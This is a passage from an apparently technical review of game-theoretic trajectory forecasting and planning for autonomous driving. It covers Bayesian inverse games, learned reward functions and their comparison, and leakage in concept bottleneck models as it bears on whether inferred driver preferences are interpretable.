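| GameFormer | 0.78 | 0.53% | 0.83 | 1.02% |
| Diffusion planner | 1.13 | 2.77% | 1.10 | 3.13% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.55 | 11.42% | 1.54 | 9.78% |

The first three methods are within 8 per cent of each other at both junctions, and their order differs between the two. On data sets of this size, explicit game layers can evidently perform about as well as GameFormer with far fewer parameters. Chen and colleagues' model has 0.45 million, compared with GameFormer's 3.62 million. The collision figures favour Chen and colleagues' model because the 3-metre collision threshold is also the safety distance in its cost function.

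Giving the three models each driver's true destination again affected their errors more than the choice of game did, reducing all three errors to between 0.25 and 0.27 metres. Removing information about other vehicles from Chen and colleagues' network raised its error at the first junction from 0.25 to 0.42. Removing the individual caution weights raised it only to 0.26.

Chen and colleagues interpret small caution weights as aggressive driving, because the vehicles with small weights are mostly fast. But a driver who is moving slowly while waiting at a junction may be no more cautious than anyone else. The weights that all drivers share, on reaching the goal, smoothness, efficiency and safety, started at 1 and ended training between 0.99 and 1.02. Chen and colleagues say that the cost terms were already well balanced. The recordings may also have contained little information about the balance,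 in which case the final weights mostly reflect their starting values.

### From forecasting to planning

A planner has to choose a car's movements as well as forecast everyone else's. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, combine an existing predictor with a game whose rewards they set by hand. The predictor supplies five possible trajectories for each surrounding vehicle, and a rule-based generator supplies 128 for the self-driving car. The method never alters these trajectories. It only changes their weights, over ten passes in which each vehicle responds to the current weights of the others:

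new weight = old weight × exp(cᵢR),

where R is the reward for a trajectory, based on distance, progress and comfort. The number cᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the estimated probability that the game explains vehicle i's recent movements better than the original predictor does. If one trajectory's reward stays 1 higher than another's for ten passes, their ratio of weights grows about 22,000-fold when cᵢ = 1, but only 2.7-fold when cᵢ = 0.1. The planner therefore relies less on the game for a driver who isn't behaving as the game implies.

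Distelzweig and colleagues tested the planner in simulation among learned traffic agents that react to it. On difficult lane changes it scored 70.0 out of 100, compared with 63.4 for the generator's own choice of trajectory and 38.0 for a planner based on GameFormer. On ordinary driving it scored 87.4, slightly below the generator's 88.5. Reasoning about mutual reactions seems to help mainly when a driver needs others to make room.

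They also replaced their predictor, which forecasts each vehicle separately, with one that forecasts all of them jointly. The score on ordinary driving, measured here among simpler rule-based traffic, fell from 89.8 to 81.9. They attribute the drop to the fact that a joint forecast already determines who yields to whom, so the game has little effect.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, return to inferring preferences. Their network takes past trajectories and a map, and outputs four cost weights for each agent, covering distance to the goal, closeness to others, leaving the lane and control effort. They train it by maximum entropy IRL, comparing each expert trajectory with 30 sampled alternatives instead of every possible path. The game uses a feedback equilibrium, so agents can react during the manoeuvre,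 unlike in TGL or Diehl and colleagues' model. Another term keeps each agent near a reference policy, and strengthens when the agent gets close to an obstacle or another agent.

In 50 simulated merges with five vehicles, this method had no collisions, compared with two for an earlier feedback game and three for an open-loop one. It had two when Liu and colleagues estimated the weights by gradient descent instead of with the network. With only two agents, gradient descent gave trajectories about as accurate as the network's. The experiments used simulations and small robots, so they don't show how well the method would explain recorded traffic. The solver also starts from an expert trajectory, which a forecaster watching strangers would not have. It is also unclear how well the network recovered the true weights, because some reported parameter errors are above 2, the largest value the error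 formula allows.

Some recent planners keep the optimisation layer but leave out the game. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) samples many joint futures for the surrounding traffic, then optimises only the self-driving car's trajectory, with particular attention to the most dangerous samples. The cost weights in such a planner describe how the self-driving car should behave and include no estimate of what the other drivers want. The optimisation treats the other drivers' sampled movements as fixed, whatever the car does.

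## Representing uncertainty about preferences

A planner that estimates what other drivers want usually settles on one set of values for each driver, even when many others would explain the driver's movements equally well. Suppose a car travels at 8 m/s on a single-lane road and a second car follows at the same speed. The second driver may want to go at 8 m/s, 14 or 20, since the recording shows only that the desired speed is at least 8. A small gap between the cars may suggest that the second driver is in a hurry, because hurried drivers tend to follow closely, but it can also mean that the driver doesn't mind being close.

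The ambiguity matters only once the first car turns off, because until then every desired speed from 8 m/s upwards leads to the same forecast. Suppose a robot car is waiting at a side road 40 metres ahead of the second car and needs four seconds to pull out. If the second driver wants to go at 8 m/s, the second car reaches the side road after five seconds. If the driver wants to go at 14 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s², it gets there after three and a half. A robot with a single estimate of 8 m/s would pull out, and its estimate would not indicate that 14 m/s fitted the observations equally well.

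### Fitting a game by maximum likelihood

Many inverse-game methods produce such single estimates. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, look for the preferences that make a noisy recording most probable. Let y be the measurements, x the true states, u the agents' actions and θ the preference parameters of all agents. The problem is to

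maximise p(y | x, u) over θ, x, u and λ, subject to G(x, u, λ; θ) = 0.

The constraint combines the equations of motion with every agent's first-order conditions for an open-loop Nash equilibrium. The multipliers λ account for how each agent's actions change later states. In the two-car speed example above, the constraint would be the two slope equations. If the measurement noise is Gaussian, maximising the likelihood means minimising the noise-weighted squared distance between the measurements and an equilibrium trajectory.

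Earlier methods took the trajectory as given and chose the parameters that came closest to satisfying the first-order conditions along it. With perfect measurements and costs that are weighted sums of features, this only requires solving linear equations, but noise quickly makes the result inaccurate. Peters and colleagues compared estimating the trajectory first and the weights afterwards with estimating both together, using 880 noisy 25-second recordings of two simulated vehicles avoiding each other. Estimating them in sequence produced games that the solver could not solve in 104 cases, and in 218 when the vehicles' speeds were hidden. Estimating both together produced none and recovered the weights more accurately.

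Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues extended the method to encounters still in progress in *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (2023). The equilibrium trajectory continues past the last measurement, so the calculation that fits the past measurements also predicts future motion. *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (2022) added inequality constraints, such as a minimum distance between cars. Researchers still use maximum likelihood, for example in the 2026 feedback-game framework of Liu and colleagues.

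The optimisation problem is not convex, because θ multiplies unknown states in the constraint, so the answer can depend on where the search starts. In the blocked-car example, it depends almost entirely on the starting point. If the observer records only speeds, and the second car has settled behind the first, every desired speed from 8 m/s upwards fits equally well. The likelihood is flat over this range, so a search that starts at 12 m/s returns 12, and one that starts at 18 m/s returns 18. More measurements of the same kind do not change this.

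Peters and colleagues rule out the all-zero reward by fixing the sum of the weights and requiring those on control effort to be positive, but these constraints can't show how fast a blocked driver would like to go.

### Filters that keep a distribution

Bayes' rule gives a distribution over preferences instead of a single value:

p(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ) p(θ).

The prior p(θ) describes how common each preference is before one has seen the driver move, and the posterior p(θ | y) describes which preferences remain plausible afterwards. The maximum likelihood estimate is the peak of the posterior under a uniform prior. It therefore doesn't use what an observer may know about drivers in general, which is the only information that can distinguish between preferences where the likelihood is flat.

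The exact posterior is intractable in most trajectory games because each candidate θ requires computing another equilibrium. One early approach was a particle filter, which keeps many candidate values and reweights them as the agents move. It must solve many games during the encounter. Its first application to this problem, by Lasse Peters in 2020, estimated only one parameter.

*LUCIDGames* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2020) uses an unscented Kalman filter to reduce the number of games that must be solved. The filter represents a Gaussian belief about q parameters by 2q + 1 chosen points, and the method solves the game once for each point at every update. It estimates three parameters per driver: desired speed, desired lane and a weight on avoiding others. Two other drivers therefore require 13 points, and three require 19. On a 16-core processor, the method ran 132 times a second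 with one other driver, 38 times with two and 11 times with three. In simulation, it reduced the error in desired speed about a hundredfold within 12 seconds, but only halved the error in the avoidance weight.

The avoidance weight has no effect while cars are far apart, so the filter can't estimate it then. Le Cleac'h and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, since the weight affects the forecast only when the cars are close, and by then it is observable. This is a fair argument for a forecast that updates continually, but a weaker one for a robot deciding whether to pull out in front of someone, because it needs the estimate before the cars are close.

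A Gaussian belief also has only one peak. Suppose half the drivers on a road want to go at about 6 m/s and half at about 14 m/s, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s in each group. A Gaussian with the same overall mean and spread assigns 19 per cent probability to speeds between 9 and 11 m/s, which only about one driver in a thousand wants. Le Cleac'h and colleagues suggest a mixture of Gaussians as an extension.

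In *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games*, Bianchin, Lefringhausen and Hirche (2026) also use a Gaussian but avoid solving a game at each update. They write the conditions for a feedback equilibrium as equations that are linear in the unknown weights, so each new measurement updates the posterior by a short formula, as in linear regression. However, the observer must measure or reconstruct the state, its rate of change and both players' actions. In a simulated shared-control task, the posterior matched the true value functions in states the system had visited and stayed wide elsewhere.

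They also compute a band for the future trajectory. With 10,000 draws, they could guarantee with 99 per cent confidence that a trajectory drawn from the posterior would leave the band at most 5.3 per cent of the time. This guarantee applies to the real player's trajectory only if the posterior is right.

### A game solver inside an autoencoder

Liu, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games*, moved the expensive computation into training and allowed posteriors with several peaks. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, extended the method to images. Both use a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to compress data into a short list of hidden numbers z and to reconstruct the data from them. For each recording, it outputs a distribution over z and not just one value. In the main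 experiment, a robot meets another car at an intersection and doesn't know where that car is going. The computation has four parts:

1. The encoder network takes the positions and headings from the last 15 time steps and outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution over z, which has 16 entries.
2. The decoder network turns each draw of z into preference parameters θ, here the two coordinates of the other car's goal.
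3. A game solver computes a local Nash equilibrium for those parameters.
4. A noise model gives the probability of the recorded positions and headings if the cars followed that equilibrium.

An ordinary variational autoencoder would use an unrestricted network to map z to the reconstruction. Here the reconstruction has to go through the game, so θ must work as a goal in the game's cost function. The cost is the sum of the squared distance to the goal, a small penalty on control effort and a steep penalty for coming too close to the other car.

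Training maximises the average over all recordings of

E[log p(y | z) + log p(z) − log q(z | y)],

where q(z | y) is the encoder's distribution, the expectation is over draws from it, and p(z) is a standard normal distribution. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The other two penalise the encoder for departing from the standard normal. If the movements reveal the goal, a narrow distribution improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty costs. If they don't, narrowing the distribution brings a penalty and no benefit, so the encoder's output stays close to p(z).

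The whole expression equals log p(y), the log-probability of the recording under the model, minus a measure of how far q is from the exact posterior over z. Raising it therefore improves the model of the data, the approximation to the posterior, or both. The gradients pass through the game solver by implicit differentiation, as in TGL.

The training data contain no goals. The method learns a prior over goals by requiring decoded draws from the standard normal to reproduce the whole collection of recordings. The decoder can turn a single peak in z into several peaks in θ. For the two groups of drivers above, it could map negative values of z to speeds near 6 m/s and positive values to speeds near 14 m/s.

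To infer θ in a new encounter, one runs the encoder once, draws values of z and passes them through the decoder. This step doesn't need the game solver, which comes after θ. Drawing 1,000 samples takes about 7 milliseconds, whereas training took about 14 hours on 560 simulated encounters, cut into 34,600 overlapping windows. Planning the robot's own movements still requires solving a game. In a demonstration with four cars, the 2024 version updated its probability distribution over the other three drivers' goals about 150 times a second.

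### The posterior for a blocked driver

Jain and colleagues tested the method on the blocked car. The front driver's desired speed was known and varied evenly between 0 and 20 m/s. The rear driver's desired speed came from the two groups described above, centred on 6 and 14 m/s. After training on 20,000 short records of both cars' speeds, the model had learned a prior that had two peaks and closely matched the true distribution. The posterior was narrow and correct when the rear driver was free to choose a speed, but broad, two-peaked and close to the prior when the front car was in the way.

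The correct posterior for this example is easy to estimate. If a blocked driver's speed shows only that the driver wants to go at least as fast as the car in front, the correct posterior is the prior with all lower speeds removed. A front car at 3 m/s removes almost nothing, so both peaks should remain. A front car at 8 m/s removes about 98 per cent of the slow group, leaving a probability of about 98 per cent that the driver wants to go at around 14 m/s. A posterior with two large peaks would then be too uncertain. Jain and colleagues illustrate the posteriors with selected trials and do not report how close they are to the exact ones.

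The prior also depends on recordings in which drivers could act on their preferences. In a traffic jam at 3 m/s, nearly everyone in both groups would drive at the same speed, so no amount of training on such data would reveal the two groups.

### Collisions at a simulated intersection

In the intersection study, the other car was equally likely to turn left across the robot's path or go straight on. Each of 1,500 trials started the robot at a random point along its lane. Before the other car reached the intersection, its movements fitted a large region of possible goals about equally well. In the trial that Jain and colleagues illustrate, maximum likelihood estimation placed the other car's goal straight ahead, so the robot committed to crossing. The other car turned left and the two collided. With the Bayesian method, the posterior at first had one peak for each manoeuvre, so the robot planned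 for both and yielded.

One Bayesian planner groups the samples into two clusters, then minimises the robot's expected cost over the posterior. The other uses only the most probable goal. The maximum-likelihood planners start their search from either a random goal or one drawn from the learned prior. Another planner draws a goal from the prior and never updates it. The table gives collision rates when the other car turned left.

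| Planner | Other car arrives first | Robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, whole posterior | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Bayesian, most probable goal | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood, random start | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, start from prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| Fixed draw from prior | 17.83% | 7.59% |

A collision here means the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot knew the true goal. The percentages in the first column correspond to 0, 1, 22, 21 and 23 collisions in 129 trials. At least in the condition where a wrong guess was most dangerous, maximum likelihood was no safer than a guess that ignored the other car's movements. Starting the search from the prior barely helped, as one would expect if the likelihood was too flat to move the estimate.

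A single estimate can still lead to few collisions. In the second row, the planner that used only the most probable goal had one collision, while maximum likelihood, which also gives a single estimate, had 22. Most of the improvement in this condition therefore came from better inference, including the learned prior, and little came from planning with the whole distribution. Planning with the whole distribution helped more when the robot arrived first, reducing collisions from 13 to 5 in 580 trials. It also avoided encounters in which both cars accelerated and then both braked. When the other car went straight on, there was no danger, and planning with the whole distribution made the robot needlessly cautious in a few trials. The study did not include a particle or Kalman filter, so it doesn't show how much safer the autoencoder is than earlier Bayesian methods.

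Jain and colleagues simulated the opponents with the same kind of game that the method assumes, including the same form of cost function. The opponents knew the true goals, and the training encounters used the same two kinds of goal as the tests. Real drivers may look further ahead, misjudge gaps or care about things the cost function leaves out. The posterior measures uncertainty about the goal assuming the game is right, so with real drivers it could be narrow and wrong. The collision rates are good evidence that a prior helps when the likelihood is flat, but they don't show how the method would perform in traffic.

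### Adding images

A car that has just come into view has no recorded movements, but its appearance may be a clue to its goal. Jain and colleagues added an image to the encoder's input and a second decoder that reconstructs the image's features from z. Because both decoders share z, the model can learn which appearances go with which goals.

They tested this in the CARLA driving simulator, with 500 trials for each version of the model. In the first test, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, so colour worked like a turn signal. The model with images inferred the other car's goal as soon as the car appeared. When a left-turning car reached the intersection first, the collision rate was 0.0 per cent with images and 1.57 per cent without. When the other car went straight, the robot steered much less with images because it didn't have to prepare for a turn.

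In the second test, colour did not predict which way a vehicle would turn, but a fifth of the vehicles were trucks, which could not turn left because of a height limit. Images again reduced unnecessary steering when the other vehicle was a truck. With left-turning cars, collisions fell from three to one in 173 trials (1.73 to 0.58 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. Images should help little in those cases, because seeing that a vehicle is a car only raises the probability of a left turn from 40 to 50 per cent. Images also help only while the association between appearance and behaviour holds. A model that has learned that blue cars turn left would make confident but wrong predictions at an intersection where they don't.

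### Uncertain behaviour instead of uncertain preferences

Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2025), in *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models*, put the uncertainty in a different place. In a mixed-strategy game, each agent chooses a probability distribution over trajectories instead of a single trajectory. Agent i's distribution pᵢ minimises

Σⱼ E[l(xᵢ, xⱼ)] + D(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ),

where the sum runs over the other agents, l is the cost of two trajectories together, and D measures how far pᵢ departs from qᵢ, the agent's nominal strategy. The nominal strategy is meant to describe what the agent would do if nobody else were there.

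A variational autoencoder generates sample trajectories from qᵢ, given the agent's recent movements and information such as its goal. The solver then lowers the weights of samples that are likely to conflict with other agents' movements, much like the planner of Distelzweig and colleagues. The cost l is a neural network, which Sun and colleagues train through the solver by comparing the weighted samples with the recorded movements. Training produces a single estimate of the cost for all agents, so the model gives a distribution over people's future movements but not over their preferences.

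Their test was in one respect harder than the intersection study, because a different game generated the data. Five agents started on a circle with a radius of 4 metres and headed for the opposite side. A standard game solver controlled four of them, using hand-written costs that were not given to the method. Training on 50 simulated trials took about 18 minutes. The robot's collision rate was 1 per cent, or 2 per cent with noisy measurements. A planner given the form of the game and the distribution of its weights had a collision rate of 2 per cent, and one given the exact costs had no collisions. Using the nominal strategies without the game resulted in a rate of 8 per cent. The method took 0.08 seconds per step, compared with 0.20 for the standard solver.

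Sun and colleagues criticise the Bayesian autoencoder for inferring only low-dimensional parameters, such as a goal, and for assuming that each agent picks one optimal trajectory. They did not test it or any other method that estimates preferences during the encounter, so there is no direct comparison of the two approaches.

The nominal strategy can fail in the blocked-car example. Sun and colleagues train it on each agent's own trajectory, but other agents were present when those trajectories were recorded. If a driver spends the whole recording behind a slow car, the autoencoder learns that such a driver goes slowly, and nothing in its training distinguishes a slow driver from a fast one who was stuck. When the front car turns off, the model may forecast that the driver behind will continue at 8 m/s.

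## Whether a preference representation makes predictions interpretable

Geiger and Straehle wanted the values inside their model to be interpretable so that engineers could verify more than its final output. Diehl and colleagues claim interpretability because they can display the inferred weights. But a person can look at a weight without learning anything about the forecast, so a useful definition of interpretability needs a test of whether the weights help people understand the forecast.

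By one definition, a preference representation makes a forecast interpretable if people who see it can do things they couldn't do with the forecast alone, such as notice that the forecast is wrong, repair it, or work out how it would change if one car left the scene. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) uses a related definition, that a model is interpretable if one can trace each output uniquely to the values of meaningful intermediate quantities. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) points out that the field has no agreed, measurable definition, and uses proxies. One proxy is whether predictions improve when a person replaces the model's intermediate values with the true ones. That test requires the true values, which exist for the colour of a bird's wing but not for what a driver wants.

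The argument that inferring preferences makes forecasts interpretable has five premises:

1. Each number has a stated meaning.
2. The inferred values are the agents' real preferences.
3. The forecast depends on those values, and not on information that bypasses them.
4. People can use the values to check, correct or anticipate the model.
5. The gain is worth any loss of accuracy.

An engineer who only wants to know what the model will do can treat "desired speed" as an adjustable setting, whether or not any driver desires that speed. To check the setting against knowledge of real drivers, the engineer also needs it to match the speed they desire.

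### What the numbers mean

TGL's desired speed is in metres per second, so anyone who drives can judge whether 30 is plausible. A weight, such as 0.4 on distance from the lane, is harder to interpret because its effect depends on the units of the feature and on all the other weights.

In a neural reward function, only the output has a stated meaning, as the reward for a given situation, while the individual parameters have none. Even so, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives a reason to inspect rewards rather than behaviour. An objective may be simpler than the behaviour that serves it, and the difference may grow as agents become more capable. The paper borrows the example of a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict the turns, but can predict that they will arrive at the airport.

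Shaping makes a neural reward harder to read, because it adds large values that have no effect on behaviour. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) replace a learned reward with a simpler equivalent before plotting it, and report that the result is often much easier to understand. The driver described earlier, whose merging bonus and later penalties cancel out, could appear as indifferent to merging.

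*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) represents the reward function as a binary tree, which is intermediate in complexity between a few weights and a neural network. Each branching point compares one variable with a threshold, and each leaf holds a constant reward. Unlike a weighted sum of speed and gap, such a tree can describe a driver who dislikes short gaps only at high speed. It might test whether the speed is above 15 m/s and, if so, whether the gap is below 20 metres, and give a negative reward only when both are true.

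Like O-MAPL, the method learns a judge's preferences from comparisons between trajectories. It builds the tree in four stages:

1. It finds a score for each whole trajectory that best fits the judge's comparisons.
2. It spreads each score evenly over the trajectory's time steps, and sets each leaf's reward to the average for the steps that fall in it.
3. It splits one leaf at a time, choosing the split that most reduces the variation within leaves.
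4. It prunes the tree step by step and keeps the size that best balances fitting the comparisons against having few leaves.

Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks with one agent each, using about 600 comparisons per task, or roughly an hour of a person's time. When a program made the comparisons using the true reward, agents trained on the resulting trees did as well as agents trained on the true reward in two tasks and slightly worse in the other two. With comparisons from 62 people, the agents trained on the trees did well in two tasks and failed in two.

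One of the trees had nine leaves, which is few enough to read. But every situation in a leaf gets the same reward, so a tree needs many leaves to approximate a smooth preference, such as a dislike of close gaps that grows as the gap shrinks. Traffic also has more variables than these tasks. Four vehicles form six pairs, each with its own gap and relative speed, and a tree that had to test them all might not stay small.

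### The right behaviour from the wrong preferences

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a minimal example of how a wrong reward can go unnoticed. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. This reward leads to the right behaviour until A is unavailable, when it leads to C, the user's last choice. On the ramp, A might be merging in front, B merging behind and C stopping at the end of the lane. If drivers in the recordings could always merge in front, and always did, the data wouldn't show how they rank the other two.

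A reward network can go wrong in this way even when it is trained directly on true rewards, which should be easier than inferring rewards from behaviour. In one environment that Michaud and colleagues used, an agent on a small grid gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block at either the top left or the bottom right. The network's input is an image of the grid before a move and another after it. To compute the reward properly, the network would have to locate the goal in the "before" image and check whether the agent covers it in the "after" image. A saliency map, which marks the inputs that most affect the output, showed that the network relied almost entirely on the "after" image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned the shortcut of outputting 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 otherwise.

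They checked this guess with images that never occur in the environment. The output was close to 1 when they removed the goal, although the agent had reached nothing, and close to 0 when they added a second goal, although the agent had just reached one of the two. With many goals, the output was negative. On ordinary data the network's outputs closely matched the true reward, so testing on held-out ordinary data would not have exposed the shortcut.

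Despite the shortcut, new agents trained on this reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in an environment with two goals. But Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail badly if the environment contained an object that made all the goals disappear, because agents would head for that object. They also give an example from driving, in which a network learns to reward braking when the brake indicator on the dashboard is lit, although the light is a result of the driver braking and not the reason for it.

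Training a new agent from scratch is a stricter test of a reward, and Jeon and colleagues found that some multi-agent methods fail it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the causes of such failures with a single agent and simulated comparisons. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied how long the original agent practised while the reward was being learned, for example from 1 million steps to 8 million. The original agent improved with more practice, but new agents trained on the finished reward did worse. They suggest that a well-practised agent supplies mostly good runs to compare, so the reward network learns little about the bad runs that a new agent begins with.

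In a second environment, the agent gets a reward for staying in one of two rooms. The reward network had little data on the other room and wrongly assigned high rewards to some places there. With a single network, some new agents earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks removed these failures and hardly affected the original agents. McKinney and colleagues used simple tasks. In the small tabular environments, the amount of practice made no significant difference, so the cause may vary between tasks.

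Traffic recordings probably have the same imbalance as the well-practised agent's runs. Most drivers are competent and most encounters end safely, so a flexible reward network has few examples of near-collisions to learn from. A short list of preference parameters can represent fewer spurious rewards, but the inferred values can still be wrong. In the two-car speed example, drivers who ignore each other can produce exactly the same speeds as drivers who adjust to each other.

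### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Training new agents is slow, and a failure may be the fault of the training algorithm and not of the reward. Gleave and colleagues therefore compare reward functions directly, with a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes shaping by replacing each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

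where capital S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. Anything that shaping adds to the reward for a move, it also adds to these averages, and the two cancel.

The driver with the merging bonus shows how. With γ = 0.9, the shaping reward is 9 for moving from ramp to motorway, −1 for staying on the motorway, −10 for returning to the ramp and 0 for staying on the ramp. If both states are equally likely, the average reward for a move is 4.5 from the ramp, −5.5 from the motorway and −0.5 overall. The merging bonus then becomes

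9 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two processed rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance D = √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Shaping affects the plain correlations that Yu and colleagues reported for MA-AIRL, but not this distance.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, even in an environment with different dynamics. The loss is at most

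16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K is at least 1, and is larger when the chosen transitions underrepresent those that the agents make. The limit is loose. A correlation of 0.99 gives a distance of about 0.07. With γ = 0.99 and K = 1, the loss could then be as high as 112‖R‖, while an agent that received a reward of ‖R‖ at every step for ever would collect only 100‖R‖. A correlation of 0.99 is also about what the earlier example gave for a learned reward that left out a rare collision penalty.

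Later work found other weaknesses. EPIC's random moves include impossible ones, such as a car jumping a kilometre in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that learned rewards are inaccurate on such moves, which lie outside their training distribution. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of EPIC's type is sound, meaning that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns possible in the environment. Researchers still build on EPIC's two steps, for example in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025).

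All these measures compare a learned reward with a reference, and nobody has a reference for real drivers. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting larger clusters of similar rewards more. But methods that share a wrong assumption, for example that drivers play a Nash equilibrium, may produce similar but wrong rewards. It might be more informative to compare rewards inferred for similar drivers at two different junctions, since real preferences should carry over between junctions, unlike side effects of a particular road layout.

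### Forecasts that bypass the preferences

Even correct preferences explain a forecast only if the forecast depends on them. In TGL's merging experiments, separate networks use the past trajectories to predict which car goes first and when it merges. Suppose an engineer raises the ramp driver's desired speed from 25 to 35 m/s. The car's movements within each mode will change, but the probability that it merges first will not. The preferences therefore don't explain that probability, which may be the most important part of the forecast.

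This bypass is a feature of the experiments, not of Geiger and Straehle's general design. A model that computed the probabilities only from each driver's reward in each equilibrium would not have it.

Diehl and colleagues' model has several paths by which information can affect its predictions without passing through the inferred preferences. The network that assigns probabilities to the modes receives an encoding of the whole scene as well as the forecast trajectories. The learned starting plans are another such path, because the solver stops before reaching an equilibrium and its output can still depend on where it started. The model forecasts almost as well without the learned starting plans, but this doesn't show how much it relies on them when they are available.

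Predicted goals raise a different problem because a goal counts as a preference in the model but is also a position that the car should reach within a few seconds. A network that outputs this position has already made much of the forecast before the game begins. Saying that a car will end up somewhere because its driver wants to be there explains little. Giving Chen and colleagues' model the true destinations reduced its error by about two-thirds, which shows how much of the forecast a goal can provide.

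One could measure how much the forecast bypasses the inferred preferences by replacing one scene's preferences with another's and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If the forecast hardly changed, the preferences would have little influence on it. Neither paper's main experiments include such a swap.

### Leakage through meaningful numbers

Researchers have studied this problem more closely in concept bottleneck models. These models first predict concepts that people have labelled, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predict the final answer, such as the bird's species, from those concepts. Leakage occurs when the predicted concepts carry information that their labels don't.

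Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used handwritten digits to show that predicted concept probabilities can carry information that the concepts themselves do not. Their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the images included no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were false for every image and gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network that received only the two predicted probabilities distinguished odd from even digits with 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probabilities varied with how much an image resembled a 4 or a 5, which revealed something about which digit it was. They had trained the concept network first, without the odd-or-even task, so its training had not rewarded it for passing on this information.

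Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another of their experiments, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the model had only two. The model scored 0.999, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a network given the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875. Joint training had encoded information about the missing concept in the other two.

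Parisini and colleagues identify four main causes of leakage, and models that infer drivers' preferences are exposed to all of them:

- Training puts too little emphasis on getting the concepts right. No data set labels drivers' preferences, so for these models there is no such training at all.
- The concept values can hold more information than the labels. Preference parameters are continuous numbers.
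- The list of concepts is incomplete. Any short list of preferences omits things that drivers care about.
- The final stage cannot represent the true relationship between concepts and answer. A game assumes an equilibrium that real drivers may not play.

A game solver is in one respect safer than the final stage of an ordinary concept model, which is a trained network and can learn to decode whatever the concepts contain. The solver applies a fixed rule for how desired speed affects movement, so it can't use the third decimal place of that speed as a code for something else. Any extra information must take the form of a preference. If the past trajectories suggest that a driver is about to slow down for another car, the preference network can lower that driver's desired speed. The forecast will then be right, but it will depend on a false preference. This may have happened with the green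 car in Diehl and colleagues' motorway example, whose driver seemed to dislike speed more when another car moved in ahead.

Measuring accuracy does not reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both predicted the concepts and the answers almost perfectly on images of simple shapes. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as its final stage allowed, while the other fell 67 percentage points short.

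They also measure leakage directly, as

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

Here I(ĉ; y) is the information that the predicted concept ĉ carries about the answer y, I(c; y) is the same quantity for the true concept c, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. Across eight data sets, the correlation between this score and the accuracy lost when true concepts replaced predicted ones ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another information-based measure and tests it mainly on synthetic data. Researchers could apply such measures to simulated drivers, whose preferences they know, but not to recorded drivers.

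### Whether some leakage is acceptable

Most work on concept models treats leakage as a defect. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), for example, describes it as making a model harder to interpret and harder to correct through its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees, arguing that a model that uses only the listed concepts is bound to be inaccurate when the list is incomplete, as it usually is. When identifying bird species with 22 concepts, a model limited to those concepts was right 47.6 per cent of the time. A model with 500 additional unlabelled values was right 73.3 per cent of the time and predicted the concepts about as well.

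Espinosa Zarlenga trained the model with an extra penalty for wrong answers given the true concepts. Correcting its concepts then improved its answers, despite the unlabelled values. The model also used the concepts in much the same way as the sealed model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for a species, compared with only 2.0 without the penalty. Two sealed models trained from different random starts shared 4.5.

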